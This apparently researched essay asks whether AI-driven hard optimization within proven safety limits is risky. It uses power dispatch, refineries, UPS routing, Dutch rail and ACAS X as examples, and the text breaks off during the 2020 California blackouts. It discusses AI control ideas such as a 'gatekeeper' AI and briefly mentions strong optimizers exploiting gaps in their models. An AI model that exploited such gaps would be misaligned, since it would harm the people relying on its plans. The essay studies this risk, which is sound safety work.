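# Is hard optimization within verified constraints dangerous in narrow operational domains?

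## What does hard optimization within verified constraints mean?

Mathematical optimization is the study of how to find the best choice that a set of rules permits. Electricity grids, airlines, parcel carriers and factories have used it for decades to plan their daily operations. A planner writes a model that lists the possible decisions, what each one costs and which combinations are impossible or forbidden. A program called a solver then searches for the cheapest plan. "Hard optimization" means continuing the search until the solver reaches the best plan the model allows, or comes within a small proven distance of it.

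Some AI safety researchers propose letting far more capable AI systems do this kind of planning within limits that have been mathematically proven safe. Others expect a stronger optimizer to exploit whatever the limits leave out. Much of the disagreement is about how optimizers pick plans, which a very small example can show.

### Two power plants

A town needs 100 MW of electricity. Plant A generates at £20 per megawatt-hour and plant B at £50, and each can supply up to 100 MW. The decision variables are the quantities the planner controls, here the two outputs $x_A$ and $x_B$. The objective is the number to minimize, the hourly cost $20x_A + 50x_B$. The constraints are the rules every plan must obey, here $x_A + x_B = 100$ with each output between 0 and 100. The plans that obey them make up the feasible region, which in this case is a line segment from "all B" to "all A".

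Substituting $x_B = 100 - x_A$ gives a cost of $5000 - 30x_A$. Moving each megawatt from B to A saves £30 an hour, so the cheapest option is to run A alone, which costs £2,000 an hour, compared with £3,500 for an even split. Grid engineers call this calculation economic dispatch.

The example is a linear program because the objective and the constraints are all weighted sums of the variables. Real plants also involve yes-or-no decisions. Suppose plant B cannot run steadily below 40 MW. Its output must be either zero or between 40 and 100 MW, and constraints built from weighted sums of continuous variables cannot express that choice. The planner therefore adds a variable $u_B$ that can only be 0 or 1 and writes $40u_B \le x_B \le 100u_B$. A problem that mixes whole-number and continuous variables in this way is a mixed-integer program. It is much harder to solve, because fifty plants that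 can each be on or off give about $10^{15}$ combinations for a single hour.

Solvers avoid trying every possible plan. The usual method, branch and bound, first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the linear program that remains. The cost of that solution is a floor, since no legal plan can be cheaper than the best plan under looser rules. The solver then splits the problem into cases (B on, B off), computes a floor for each, and discards any case whose floor is above the cost of the best plan found so far. The difference between that plan's cost and the lowest remaining floor is the optimality gap. If the solver has found a plan that costs £2,040 and proved that no plan costs less than £2,000, its plan is at most £40, or about 2%, more expensive than the best one. An operator may well stop there, and this still counts as hard optimization because they stop only once the solver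 has proved that almost nothing is left to gain.

### Why optimal plans sit on the limits

The optimum in the example lies at one end of the segment, and something similar happens in every linear program. With more variables, the feasible region becomes a polygon or its higher-dimensional counterpart, with flat sides and corners. Cost changes at a constant rate along any straight line, so unless it is the same everywhere, it falls in some direction from any plan inside the region and keeps falling until the plan reaches a limit. The plan can then move along that limit in whatever direction still lowers the cost until it reaches another limit, and so on until it has no room left to move, which happens at a corner. If the cost is constant along an edge, the corner at its end is as good as any other point on it. Therefore, whenever an optimum exists and the region has corners, some corner is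 optimal.

At a corner, at least as many constraints hold with equality as there are decision variables. A dispatch problem with 10,000 variables therefore has an optimal plan that reaches at least 10,000 limits at once, though many of these are harmless, such as the lower limit of zero on an idle plant's output. The same is true of mixed-integer programs, because they become linear programs once the on/off choices are fixed.

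Suppose the river is too warm this week to cool plant A above 80 MW, and the model doesn't include river temperature. A plan picked at random from the segment has a one in five chance of exceeding A's limit, and the average shortfall over all plans is 2 MW. The optimizer always picks $x_A = 100$, which leaves the town 20 MW short, ten times the average for a random plan.

An omission elsewhere might do no harm. If the warm water had affected plant B instead, the optimal plan would still have worked, because it leaves B idle. But respecting a limit that matters usually costs money, so leaving it out of the model makes the plans that violate it look cheap. A model gap is any difference between the model and the real system that affects a plan's outcome. Model exploitation is preferring a plan because of such a gap. It can result from arithmetic alone, as in the river example, without any intent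 by the solver.

### Mild optimization

One response is mild optimization, which means deliberately stopping at a good enough plan, or choosing at random among good plans, instead of taking the best one. Its standard form is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed while at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, a quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, for instance actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform them, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm from whatever the utility function leaves out is at most $1/q$ times what it was. That is ten times for the top 10% and a hundred times for the top 1%. If human dispatchers, who know about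 the river, overload plant A in one plan out of a hundred, a quantilizer drawing from the cheapest tenth of their plans overloads it at most one time in ten, while the hard optimizer always does. The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, which is a problem here because operators make this decision all day long.

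### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The other response leaves the search at full strength and tries to prove that the system stays within its limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general form of this approach. It defines a guaranteed safe system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof that others can check, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

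For the town, the world model would cover the plants and the demand, and the specification might require the chance of unmet demand in any hour to stay below one in 100,000. Under the definition, the world model should also include every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, include too many bad possibilities rather than too few. A careful modeller might enter plant A's capacity as anything between 70 and 100 MW, without claiming to know the odds. A verifier using that model would reject the plan that runs A alone, whether or not the river is warm. This safeguard depends on somebody having thought that the capacity might vary.

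Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would bring. Verifiers run from level 0, no quantitative guarantee at all, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read, and only levels 8 to 10 give strong guarantees. Narrow operations are at the easy end of the scheme. Engineers already build world models by hand where the environment is known or controllable, as for aircraft controllers, and writing safety specifications is routine in automated control. For the world economy, or for the behaviour of human users, the same researchers doubt that a fully manual model can be accurate enough. (Some critics doubt that any model can be.)

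Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a system that provably meets its specification in the model will meet it in reality over $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Setting a grid's plan every half hour takes 17,520 steps a year. The guarantee for the year is about 98% if the error chance is one in a million per step, but only about 17% if it is one in ten thousand. The true odds may be far better, since this is only a lower bound, but a proof with a 17% guarantee doesn't provide much reassurance.

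The framework does not restrict how hard the system searches. One of its worked examples describes hard optimization within verified constraints without using the term. In it, an AI model trained for optimal allocation assigns computing work in a data centre within economic, legal and security constraints.

### ARIA's programme and its change of course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of ambitious research, took up the idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of an ARIA programme, described a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The programme aimed to show, in at least one narrow domain, a decision tool or controller that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. Candidates included balancing electricity grids and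 managing supply chains. Dalrymple wanted early applications where the science was settled, small differences in starting conditions did not make prediction unreliable, and an existing method provided a baseline. The main difficulty should be that "there's just a lot of moving parts".

The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team for its £18m machine-learning strand. Dalrymple said in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities the strand was meant to develop would probably arrive without it. In a new version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann, by then programme director, confirmed the cancellation, moved the £18m into tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and made cybersecurity the initial focus. She added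 that international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the £59m programme opened a call on 4 September 2026 for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

None of these reasons involves a failed trial on a power grid, so the change of course is weak evidence against the original idea, though it doesn't support the idea either. Ammann still lists energy dispatch and supply chains as applications, but only after the tools mature.

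### The dispute

The argument for hard optimization within verified constraints is that if a proof shows every feasible plan is acceptable, then the optimal feasible plan is acceptable too, however cleverly the solver searched for it. The solver's inner workings don't matter either. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the guarantee would hold even for an AI system that nobody can interpret.

Optimizing less strongly costs the town money. Choosing at random from the cheapest tenth of its feasible plans gives an average bill of £2,150 an hour, which is £150 (7.5%) above the optimum. If the proof is sound, the extra spending adds no safety. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) makes a similar argument about AI agents in general: optimizing less strongly restricts all planning, significantly reduces performance and is unlikely to be a safeguard worth that loss.

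There is also an argument for hard optimization that does not assume a perfect model. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *when to use quantilization*, divides the true value of an action into an explicit part $U$, which the designers wrote down, and an implicit part $I$, which they did not. If the implicit part can never fall below some fixed loss, $-c$, then every strategy's expected true value is at least its expected $U$ minus $c$, and a planner might as well always take the action with the highest $U$. The main exception is when $c$ is large and human demonstrators' implicit losses are known to be small. Copying the demonstrators may then give a better guarantee.

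Opponents can accept the proof's logic and still dispute the model it relies on. The proof shows that every feasible plan is acceptable in the model. But the solver also uses the model to choose among those plans, so it favors the ones the model is too optimistic about, as in the river example. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a mathematical treatment of quantilizers, makes the general point that aggressively optimizing a proxy is likely to lead outside the region where the proxy is useful. If hidden losses have no limit, the essay's result reverses. A planner that always settles on one best action can then suffer an arbitrarily large loss, because all the hidden harm may lie in that action.

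Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019) distinguishes four forms of this law and argues that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power. The adversarial form, in which some agent manipulates the measure, comes last and is the hardest to observe at low power. If that is right, decades of safe dispatch by ordinary solvers are limited evidence about how a much stronger optimizer would behave.

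Dalrymple and colleagues partly concede this. They warn that a specification may need to be highly accurate when the system has strong planning abilities, and they require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, to relieve the pressure to optimize further. That helps with the specification, but the separate cost objective still rewards any saving. A solution costing £1,999 scores better than one costing £2,000, so the solver will go as far as the model's limits allow to save £1.

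Both arguments seem valid as far as they go, but they differ over $c$, the worst loss that the unmodelled part of the world can cause. The LessWrong essay calls bounded losses unrealistic in general, because an AI's actions can cause astronomical harm. That is hard to dispute for an AI free to act as it likes, but much less plausible for a program that sends two numbers to two power plants. The worst pair of numbers might black out the town or wreck a turbine, but the harm would stop there. Real operations fall between these two cases.

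### "Narrow", "verified" and "catastrophe"

A narrow operational domain is a bounded, repeated task with a fixed set of decisions, such as dispatching power plants or rostering crews. A domain can be narrow and still affect everyone in a country, as national power dispatch does. The optimizer's actuation scope, which is the set of real-world effects its outputs can cause without further approval, limits the harm it can do. A solver whose plan goes to a control room for approval has a smaller scope than the same solver wired directly to the plants. Some uses that AI safety researchers have in mind fall outside the definition of a narrow domain because finding new kinds of action is part of the task. Dalrymple's 2024 list included research planning and complex business processes, and *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* has an example in which an AI designs interventions to stabilise the climate.

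Constraints are verified when a checked proof shows that obeying them satisfies the safety specification, given the world model. This is a higher standard than a solver's certification of a plan, which shows only that the plan obeys the constraints as written and lies within some distance of the optimum. In industry, confidence that the written constraints are sufficient for safety generally rests on engineering judgement, testing and experience. Existing solvers have therefore mostly optimized within constraints that were well tested rather than verified, and these solvers are far weaker than the optimizers under discussion.

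A catastrophe is mass death or an irreversible, society-wide loss. A costly disruption is one from which people recover, such as cancelled flights, spoiled stock or an evening without power. Disruptions can be very expensive and can kill people, so operators have good reason to prevent them, but showing that hard optimization causes disruptions does not by itself show that it risks catastrophe. A disruption can become a catastrophe if it lasts long enough. A national grid failure that lasts an evening is a disruption, but one that lasts for weeks in midwinter, with water supplies and hospitals failing in turn, could become a catastrophe.

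## What does the operating record of exact optimization show?

The case for hard optimization rests partly on experience. Chevron began planning its refineries with linear programs in the early 1970s, according to a profile by INFORMS (2018), a professional society for operations research. Power grids, railways and parcel carriers have since built their own large planning systems. How much this experience supports the case depends first on how hard these systems actually optimize.

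### Power plants in the central United States

Grid operators come closest to the definition. The Midcontinent Independent System Operator (MISO) runs the transmission grid and the wholesale electricity market for much of the central United States, and every day it decides which power plants will run the next day. This is called the unit commitment problem. *On MIP Formulations for the Unit Commitment* (Knueven, Ostrowski and Watson, 2018) describes it as foundational to running and planning power systems. It is the same problem as in the two-plant town, including the on/off choices, but with many more plants, a network of power lines between them and limits on how fast each plant can change its output. MISO's model covers 36 time intervals and starts with about 200 transmission constraints in each, or about 7,200 in total.

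MISO gives the solver 1,200 seconds to reach an optimality gap of at most 0.1%, according to MISO staff slides published by FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator. In a small percentage of cases, the solver stops with a large gap. The main causes are the number of transmission constraints and of virtual bids, which are purely financial trades on the next day's price. Without the transmission constraints, the solver needs only about 100 seconds.

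The gap applies only to the constraints given to the solver. A second program tests the finished schedule against the whole network, and if the schedule overloads a line, the planners add that line's limit and solve again. Repeating this until no overload remains would give the true optimum. In practice operators allow only a few rounds, which is faster but suboptimal, according to another set of slides from FERC (2020). Most of the later rounds only "polish" the plan. FERC's *Experience and Future R&D on Improving MISO* (2020) describes MISO's version, which fixes about 80% of the on/off variables, drops about 80% of the transmission constraints as unlikely to matter, and solves what remains.

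MISO's staff estimated a benefit of $34m a year from modeling combined-cycle plants, whose gas and steam turbines can run in several configurations, in more detail (FERC, 2020 slides). That gain comes from describing the plants better, but the extra detail is practical only if the solver can handle it. According to the same slides, rewriting the equations cut solving time by 30% in daily use and by 66% with a prototype of the detailed model.

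### Chevron's refineries

*Optimizing Chevron's Refineries* describes a linear program that the company's seven refineries use to choose crude oils, products and process settings. Chevron estimates that this work is worth close to $1bn a year and has been worth about $10bn over three decades. INFORMS reports that the company processes almost two million barrels of crude a day, so $1bn a year is roughly $1.40 a barrel.

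The program finds the exact optimum of an approximate model. When several streams flow into one tank, the sulphur content of the mixture depends on their proportions. The amount of sulphur in each product is then one unknown multiplied by another, which a linear program cannot represent. Chevron's software handles this with distributive recursion, which starts with an estimate of the mixture's quality, solves the linear program, recalculates the quality from the solution and repeats until the two values agree. A different starting estimate can lead to a different final plan, and the procedure does not prove that either plan is the best.

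The linear model can also gradually stop matching the plant. A vendor's announcement in Offshore Technology describes a remedy in which a detailed simulator, calibrated on live plant data, periodically checks and updates the linear models.

### Parcel routes at UPS

UPS has about 55,000 delivery drivers in the United States, who each visit 140 to 160 customers a day. Its ORION software decides the order of the stops, and 150 stops have about $10^{262}$ possible orders. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis et al., 2017) explains that an exact integer program took too long, because drivers leave as soon as their vans are full and one wasted minute per driver per day would cost UPS $15m a year. UPS therefore uses a metaheuristic, a collection of search rules that keep improving a route without calculating a lower bound on the cost of the best one. During the four hours of loading,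 ORION recalculates every route from scratch once a minute. Nobody knows how far its routes are from the optimum, so it doesn't meet the definition of hard optimization.

Even this weaker kind of search had problems because its model was incomplete and partly wrong. A UPS team spent several months following the first version's routes by car and concluded that drivers could not use them. The software scheduled deliveries to businesses near the end of the day, when the driver was supposed to be collecting parcels from them. It did not account for how the van was loaded, so drivers lost time looking for packages. The maps put some customers in the wrong place and gave wrong travel times. There were few written rules for what made a good route, so the engineers had to work out the rules by building routes by hand.

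They then limited how far each customer could move from the usual position in the route, and added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. The position limits and delivery windows are soft constraints, meaning the software may break one if the saving is larger than the penalty.

ORION cost $295m to develop and deploy, and it had saved $320m by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save $300m to $400m a year at full deployment, about 1% of the 2015 revenue of the company's US small-package business. An internal finance group outside the project checked the savings estimate. The expected cut of 100 million miles a year is about seven miles per driver per working day, which agrees with the six to eight miles that FreightWaves' *FreightTech 25* reports were saved on a typical route.

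### The Dutch railway timetable

On 10 December 2006 Netherlands Railways replaced a timetable whose basic structure dated from 1970. The new one had to fit about 5,500 trains a day onto one of the busiest networks in Europe. Planners built a one-hour pattern and repeated it through the day. As Correia Duarte, Dauzère-Pérès and colleagues (2025), in *50 years of OR in railway timetabling and rolling stock planning*, set out the standard method, each arrival or departure $i$ gets a minute $\pi_i$ between 0 and 59, and linked events must satisfy

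$$l \le (\pi_j - \pi_i) \bmod 60 \le u.$$

If a journey must take 15 to 17 minutes, a train that leaves at minute 50 can arrive at minute 6, because $(6-50) \bmod 60 = 16$. Similar limits keep trains apart on shared track and leave passengers time to change.

The simplest form of timetabling is to find any timetable that satisfies every constraint. The Dutch system "is by all means not an optimizer", according to *NS planning problem*, a student paper, and its users treat the feasible timetable as a starting point. The railway used optimization at other stages. Leo Kroon, who worked for the railway and for Erasmus University, describes how CPLEX, a commercial solver, assigned trains to routes and platforms within stations. Another model distributed spare minutes across the timetable to minimize the average delay under simulated disturbances. The railway used other models for rolling stock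 and crews.

Huisman (2009), in *The New Dutch Timetable*, reports that planners generated ten timetables and estimated the profit of each, and that the board made the final choice by asking for a combination of two. Punctuality reached a record in 2007, the first full year. The rolling-stock tool cut the distance carriages travelled by 6%. Huisman puts the financial benefit at €50m a year, plus €20m from a fare increase the railway had earned by its punctuality. Kroon, Huisman and colleagues (2009), in *The new Dutch timetable*, put the benefit at €40m and expect it to rise to €70m.

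Among these operators, only MISO has a proven optimality gap on its main decision, and that gap does not account for constraints that appear later. Most of the industrial record concerns good plans made under very detailed constraints, with selected parts optimized exactly. The financial benefits are still large. At UPS, the only company whose figures allow a comparison with revenue, they are about 1% of revenue.

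### Did failures change as solvers improved?

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes how Thorsten Koch and colleagues (2022) compared solvers from 2020 with those from about 2001. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites that work and a later review for its figure that mixed-integer solvers have become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, including hardware gains. A problem that once took 20 minutes would now take between about a millisecond and about a second. Running linear programs on graphics processors is making solvers faster still.

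Much of the improvement came from better software. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that mixed-integer solvers became 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015 on unchanged hardware. Such figures deserve some caution. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that the chief executive of Gurobi, which sells a leading solver, designed and analysed one long-running benchmark and had an incentive to show progress. But that benchmark cut off long searches, which made the older solvers look better than they were.

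This growth is the closest thing to a natural experiment on optimizer strength. If stronger search exploited models in new ways, the kinds of failure should have changed over those two decades, but the four cases show no such change. UPS's early routes failed because of bad maps and missing rules. A decade later, some drivers could still beat ORION, and Holland and colleagues gave similar reasons: details that a person would easily notice and shortcomings in the data models.

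At MISO, the concern was that solvers were too slow. FERC's *HIPPO* (2019) lists higher costs and reduced reliability among the effects of slow solution times. The HIPPO project aimed to solve MISO's daily problem ten times faster, and Chen (2019), in *MISO R&D on Improving the Efficiency of Market Clearing Software*, reports that it had achieved more than a fourfold speedup. Solvers also have bugs, and Hoen, Kamp and Gleixner (2024), in *MIP-DD*, present a tool for tracking them down. These bugs produce wrong solutions to the model as written, whereas model exploitation occurs when a solver correctly solves a model that misrepresents the real problem.

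However, this is a weak experiment, as the two-plant town shows. The town's model omits the river's 80 MW limit on plant A. A solver that stops within 5% of the £2,000 optimum runs A at 96.7 MW or more, and one that stops within 0.1% runs it at 99.9 MW or more. Both overload the plant, by at least 16.7 and 19.9 MW respectively, so the tighter tolerance makes little difference to the town. A solver within a few percent of the optimum may already have found most of the errors worth exploiting. Making it a thousand times faster would then change little on the same model, and no solver can improve on a plan already proved optimal for that model.

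Operators have mostly used the extra speed to improve their models. MISO was able to model combined-cycle plants in more detail, and it has tested a planning tool that weighs hundreds of scenarios for wind, demand and power exchanges with neighbouring grids. *Stochastic Look-Ahead Commitment*, by Knueven, Faqiry and colleagues, describes the tool. Optimizers and models therefore improved together, and the record can't separate their effects. A clean test would run an old and a new solver on the same model and compare what happened in the real operation, but none of these operators describes such a test.

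### What a record without catastrophes can prove

Suppose that ten grid operators have each used a solver for fifteen years, which makes 150 operator-years, and that no catastrophe has occurred. (The numbers are illustrative.) If every operator-year carries the same independent chance $p$ of a catastrophe, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{150}$. At $p = 2\%$ this is about 5%. A higher rate would make the clean record even less likely, so 2% is the 95% upper bound. For $n$ years in general,

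$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported complication rates of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). The true rate may be far below the bound, but the count alone cannot show that. At 2% a year, an operator would have a 64% chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 a year would take 30,000 operator-years without a catastrophe.

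According to O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, the rule also requires independent events with a constant probability. But operators share suppliers. *HIPPO* (Pan, 2018) lists MISO, GE (an equipment maker), Gurobi and a US national laboratory as partners in one project, and both MISO and the Dutch railway have used CPLEX. An error in a shared solver, or in a shared way of modelling power plants, could affect several operators in the same year. In the extreme case, all ten would fail together or not at all, so the 150 operator-years would amount to only fifteen independent observations and the bound would rise to about 18%.

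Successive years at one operator may also depend on each other, because the same flaw can remain in the model throughout. If the town's river gets too warm only once in 50 years, 20 years have a 67% chance of passing without trouble, even though the optimal plan is certain to fail when it does. Assuming a constant probability is just as doubtful for operators who have replaced their solvers, models and many of their power plants over the years.

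Engineers have more information than the count. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for using all of the available information, and warns that a deliberately conservative bound can backfire when later decisions rely on it. For parcel routes, the relevant information is the actuation scope. ORION can make parcels late, waste fuel or send a driver down a dangerous road, but no ordering of 150 stops can cause mass death. On Dutch railways, signals separately keep a second train out of an occupied section of track, so a bad timetable makes trains late but should not make them collide.

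This reasoning supports a far lower probability of catastrophe than $3/n$, and would have done so after ORION's first week. I think it is the better argument for the safety of these systems, but it doesn't carry over to an optimizer with a wider scope. UPS's years without a catastrophe are almost no evidence about the safety of national power dispatch, where the worst plan could black out a country.

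### Human correction and missing cases

The record also reflects people and software working together. UPS drivers may depart from ORION's order of stops, and Jack Levis, who led the project, told Transport Topics that "drivers can do some things that ORION can't do". When he spoke to Esri, a mapping software company, a person still decided which van and driver took each package. UPS planners can also add extra time where traffic is bad. In the Netherlands, planners developed the feasible timetable further, and the board made the final choice.

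Manual correction also weakens the statistical evidence. If staff catch nine out of ten dangerous plans before they are carried out, 150 clean operator-years put an upper limit of about 20% a year on the rate of dangerous plans, compared with 2% if nobody intervenes. A clean record does not by itself show that removing the staff would be safe, because their corrections are part of the reason it is clean.

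Operators don't always take the full saving available. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2005) reports that an optimization model helped the railway cut personnel costs by about $4.8m a year, or 1.2%, and that more than $7m was possible.

A count of the failures officially attributed to an optimizer will be too low, because an optimized plan can contribute to a failure that is blamed on something else. In the winters of 2009 to 2012, the Dutch rail network came to a complete standstill a couple of times. Fioole, Huisman and colleagues, in *Reduced (winter) timetable in the Netherlands*, attribute this to severe weather, which was certainly the trigger. But the remedy in their title is a reduced timetable, which suggests that the density of the normal one contributed. The same difficulty arises with airline and supply-chain breakdowns,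 where investigators can often name a storm or a management decision as the cause.

Published cases also overrepresent successes. The UPS and Dutch accounts come from the operators' staff and research partners, who were presenting their work for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for successful applications of operations research. After the first version of ORION failed, UPS set a twelve-month deadline to prove the concept or close the project. If the second version had also failed, the company would have had little reason to publish the story.

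Some dangerous uses may never have been attempted, and others may have stayed secret. Correia Duarte and colleagues describe a 1955 study by Harris and Ross for the US Air Force that calculated the maximum flow of traffic through the railways of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe and used the result to find the network's bottleneck. The study remained classified until 1999. It used ordinary network optimization, and any danger lay in what its readers might do with the answer. Public records of commercial operations cannot show how many other military uses occurred or how they turned out.

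## What does verification cover, and what does it leave out?

Someone who calls an optimized plan "verified" may mean that the plan obeys the written constraints, that obeying those constraints satisfies the safety specification, or that the world model matches the real system. Mathematical proof can establish the first two claims if everything is written down precisely. The third is an empirical claim, which operators can test but never prove.

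### Does the plan obey the written constraints?

Anyone can check a single plan by putting its numbers into each constraint. But solvers calculate with rounded numbers, so they have to tolerate small violations. A typical solver accepts a plan that breaks a constraint by less than about a millionth, and treats a value within about 0.00001 of a whole number as whole.

These tolerances usually do no harm, but a carelessly written model can magnify them. Suppose the engineers in the two-plant town limit plant A to 90 MW. Meeting the 100 MW demand then requires plant B, whose minimum output is 40 MW, so the best plan takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B and costs £3,200 an hour. The model enforces B's minimum with the on/off constraint $40u_B \le x_B \le 100u_B$. A modeller who does not know B's capacity might replace the 100 with a million, relying on a separate constraint to cap B's output.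 The solver can then set $u_B$ to 0.00001, count it as zero, and run B at 10 MW while the model records B as off. Because that plan costs only £2,300 an hour, the solver will choose it and report that every constraint holds.

Rounding can also make a solver discard a group of plans that contains the best one. An exact solver avoids both errors by calculating with fractions. It can also record its proof in a certificate that others can check. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (2016) introduced a certificate format called VIPR, a program to check the certificates, and an extension to an exact version of the academic solver SCIP that produces them. Each certificate states the problem and then lists inequalities, each derived from earlier lines by a simple rule. For the town, with the correct constraint, the list could run as follows.

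1. Demand is 100 MW and A supplies at most 90 MW, so $x_B \ge 10$.
2. Since $x_B \le 100u_B$, it follows that $u_B \ge 0.1$.
3. $u_B$ is a whole number, so $u_B \ge 1$.
4. Since $x_B \ge 40u_B$, it follows that $x_B \ge 40$.
5. The cost is $20(x_A + x_B) + 30x_B$, which is at least $2000 + 1200 = 3200$.

A reader can check these lines without knowing how the solver searched. In harder problems, the proof has to split into cases, such as B on and B off. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Verifying MILP Certificates* (2023) explains that each derived line therefore records the rule that produced it, the data the rule used and the assumptions it depends on. The paper also defines a valid certificate mathematically, so general-purpose logic software can do the checking.

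Proving that a plan is the cheapest adds little to safety, because a plan that costs 3% too much is not dangerous. Certificates matter more when a solver reports that no plan exists, since a grid operator might cut off customers because of that report. An engineer can also use the solver to search for a plan that obeys all the constraints and still overloads a power line. A certificate that no such plan exists proves that the constraints prevent overloads in the model.

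Industry has been slow to adopt this technology, partly because exact arithmetic takes longer. *A Safe Computational Framework for Integer Programming applied to Chvátal's Conjecture* (2018) notes that most solvers produce no output that would let anyone verify their results. It also warns that a VIPR check covers only the problem written in the certificate file, which may differ from the intended problem because of programming errors. The paper dealt with a conjecture about families of sets, which involves no physical system. In a power grid application, the intended problem could also misrepresent the grid.

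### Do the constraints imply the safety specification?

The aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS X is a good test of this question because its rules were generated by an optimizer. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Engineers had written the rules of its predecessor, TCAS, by hand. For ACAS X, they described each encounter by a few numbers, including the height difference, the two vertical speeds and the seconds left until the paths cross. They divided the range of each number into steps, which produced a very large grid of situations, and assigned a large penalty to a near collision and small penalties to alerts and changes of advice.

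Dynamic programming then found the best advice for every situation on the grid by working backwards from the crossing. With one second left, the computer compares the possible pieces of advice directly. With two seconds left, it adds the immediate cost of each piece of advice to the expected cost of the situations that may follow, which it has already calculated. In general,

$$V_t(s) = \min_a \Big[\, c(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t-1}(s') \Big],$$

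where $V_t(s)$ is the lowest expected cost in situation $s$ with $t$ seconds left, $c(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of advice $a$, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the chance that situation $s'$ comes next. The computer on board looks up the results in a table.

The table is optimal for the grid and penalties that the engineers chose, but that does not guarantee that pilots who follow its advice will always stay clear of the other aircraft. The calculation minimizes an average, so the table can allow a small collision risk in a rare situation to avoid many needless alerts. Real aircraft also fly between the grid points.

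In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory tested the advice against this stricter standard. They described the motion of the aircraft with continuous equations instead of a grid, and assumed that the other aircraft keeps its course and speed and that the pilot follows the advice with at least a set acceleration. They then used a theorem prover to prove in which situations each piece of advice can never lead to a near collision, meaning a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

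A simplified calculation shows what such a safe region looks like. A pilot in level flight is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, takes five seconds to react and then accelerates upwards at a quarter of $g$. If the other aircraft is flying level at the same height, the pilot is 100 feet above it about 11 seconds after the advice. If the other aircraft is climbing at 1,000 feet a minute, this takes about 32 seconds. If the aircraft will pass each other in 20 seconds, "climb" is therefore safe in the first case but not in the second, where "descend" would give 100 feet of separation within about six seconds.

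The researchers compared their safe regions with the advice in the version of ACAS X then under development, and found situations in which a pilot who followed the advice exactly could still have come dangerously close to the other aircraft. ACAS X re-evaluates its advice every second, so it can sometimes correct unsafe advice in time. The researchers found these errors, which the optimization had left in place, while engineers could still change the table.

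The proof depends on assumptions about how people behave. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, killing 71 people. One crew had received a TCAS advisory to climb, but an air traffic controller had told them to descend, and they followed the controller. A proof that assumes pilots follow TCAS advisories does not cover that accident.

### Does the world model match the world?

On the evening of 14 August 2020, during a severe heatwave, the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) ordered rotating power cuts for the first time since 2001. CAISO runs the grid and the wholesale market for about 80% of the state's electricity demand. About 492,000 customers lost power for 15 to 150 minutes that evening, and about 321,000 lost it for 8 to 90 minutes the next, according to the *Preliminary Root Cause Analysis* (2020) by CAISO, the state's utilities regulator (CPUC) and its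 energy commission (CEC). A separate analysis by CAISO's independent Department of Market Monitoring covers the same events. Its *Report on system and market conditions, issues and performance* (2020) puts the cuts that CAISO requested at about 1,000 MW on the first evening and 500 MW on the second.

Part of the trouble began in the day-ahead market, where a solver matches offers to sell power with bids from local suppliers and exporters. For the peak hour of 14 August, local suppliers bid for 43,416 MW, but actual demand reached 46,802 MW, 3,386 MW more. The solver worked from the bids, so some power that Californians would need the next day looked available for export. Virtual bids can have the same effect, because the solver counts a trader's offer as supply even if there is no power plant to produce the power.

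CAISO had a safeguard against this. After the market closes, a reliability step replaces the demand bids with CAISO's own forecast and removes the virtual bids. The forecast for the 14 August peak was 45,977 MW, only 825 MW too low. If real plants cannot cover both the forecast and the exports, the step is supposed to resolve the shortage by a list of priorities, which can mean cutting exports.

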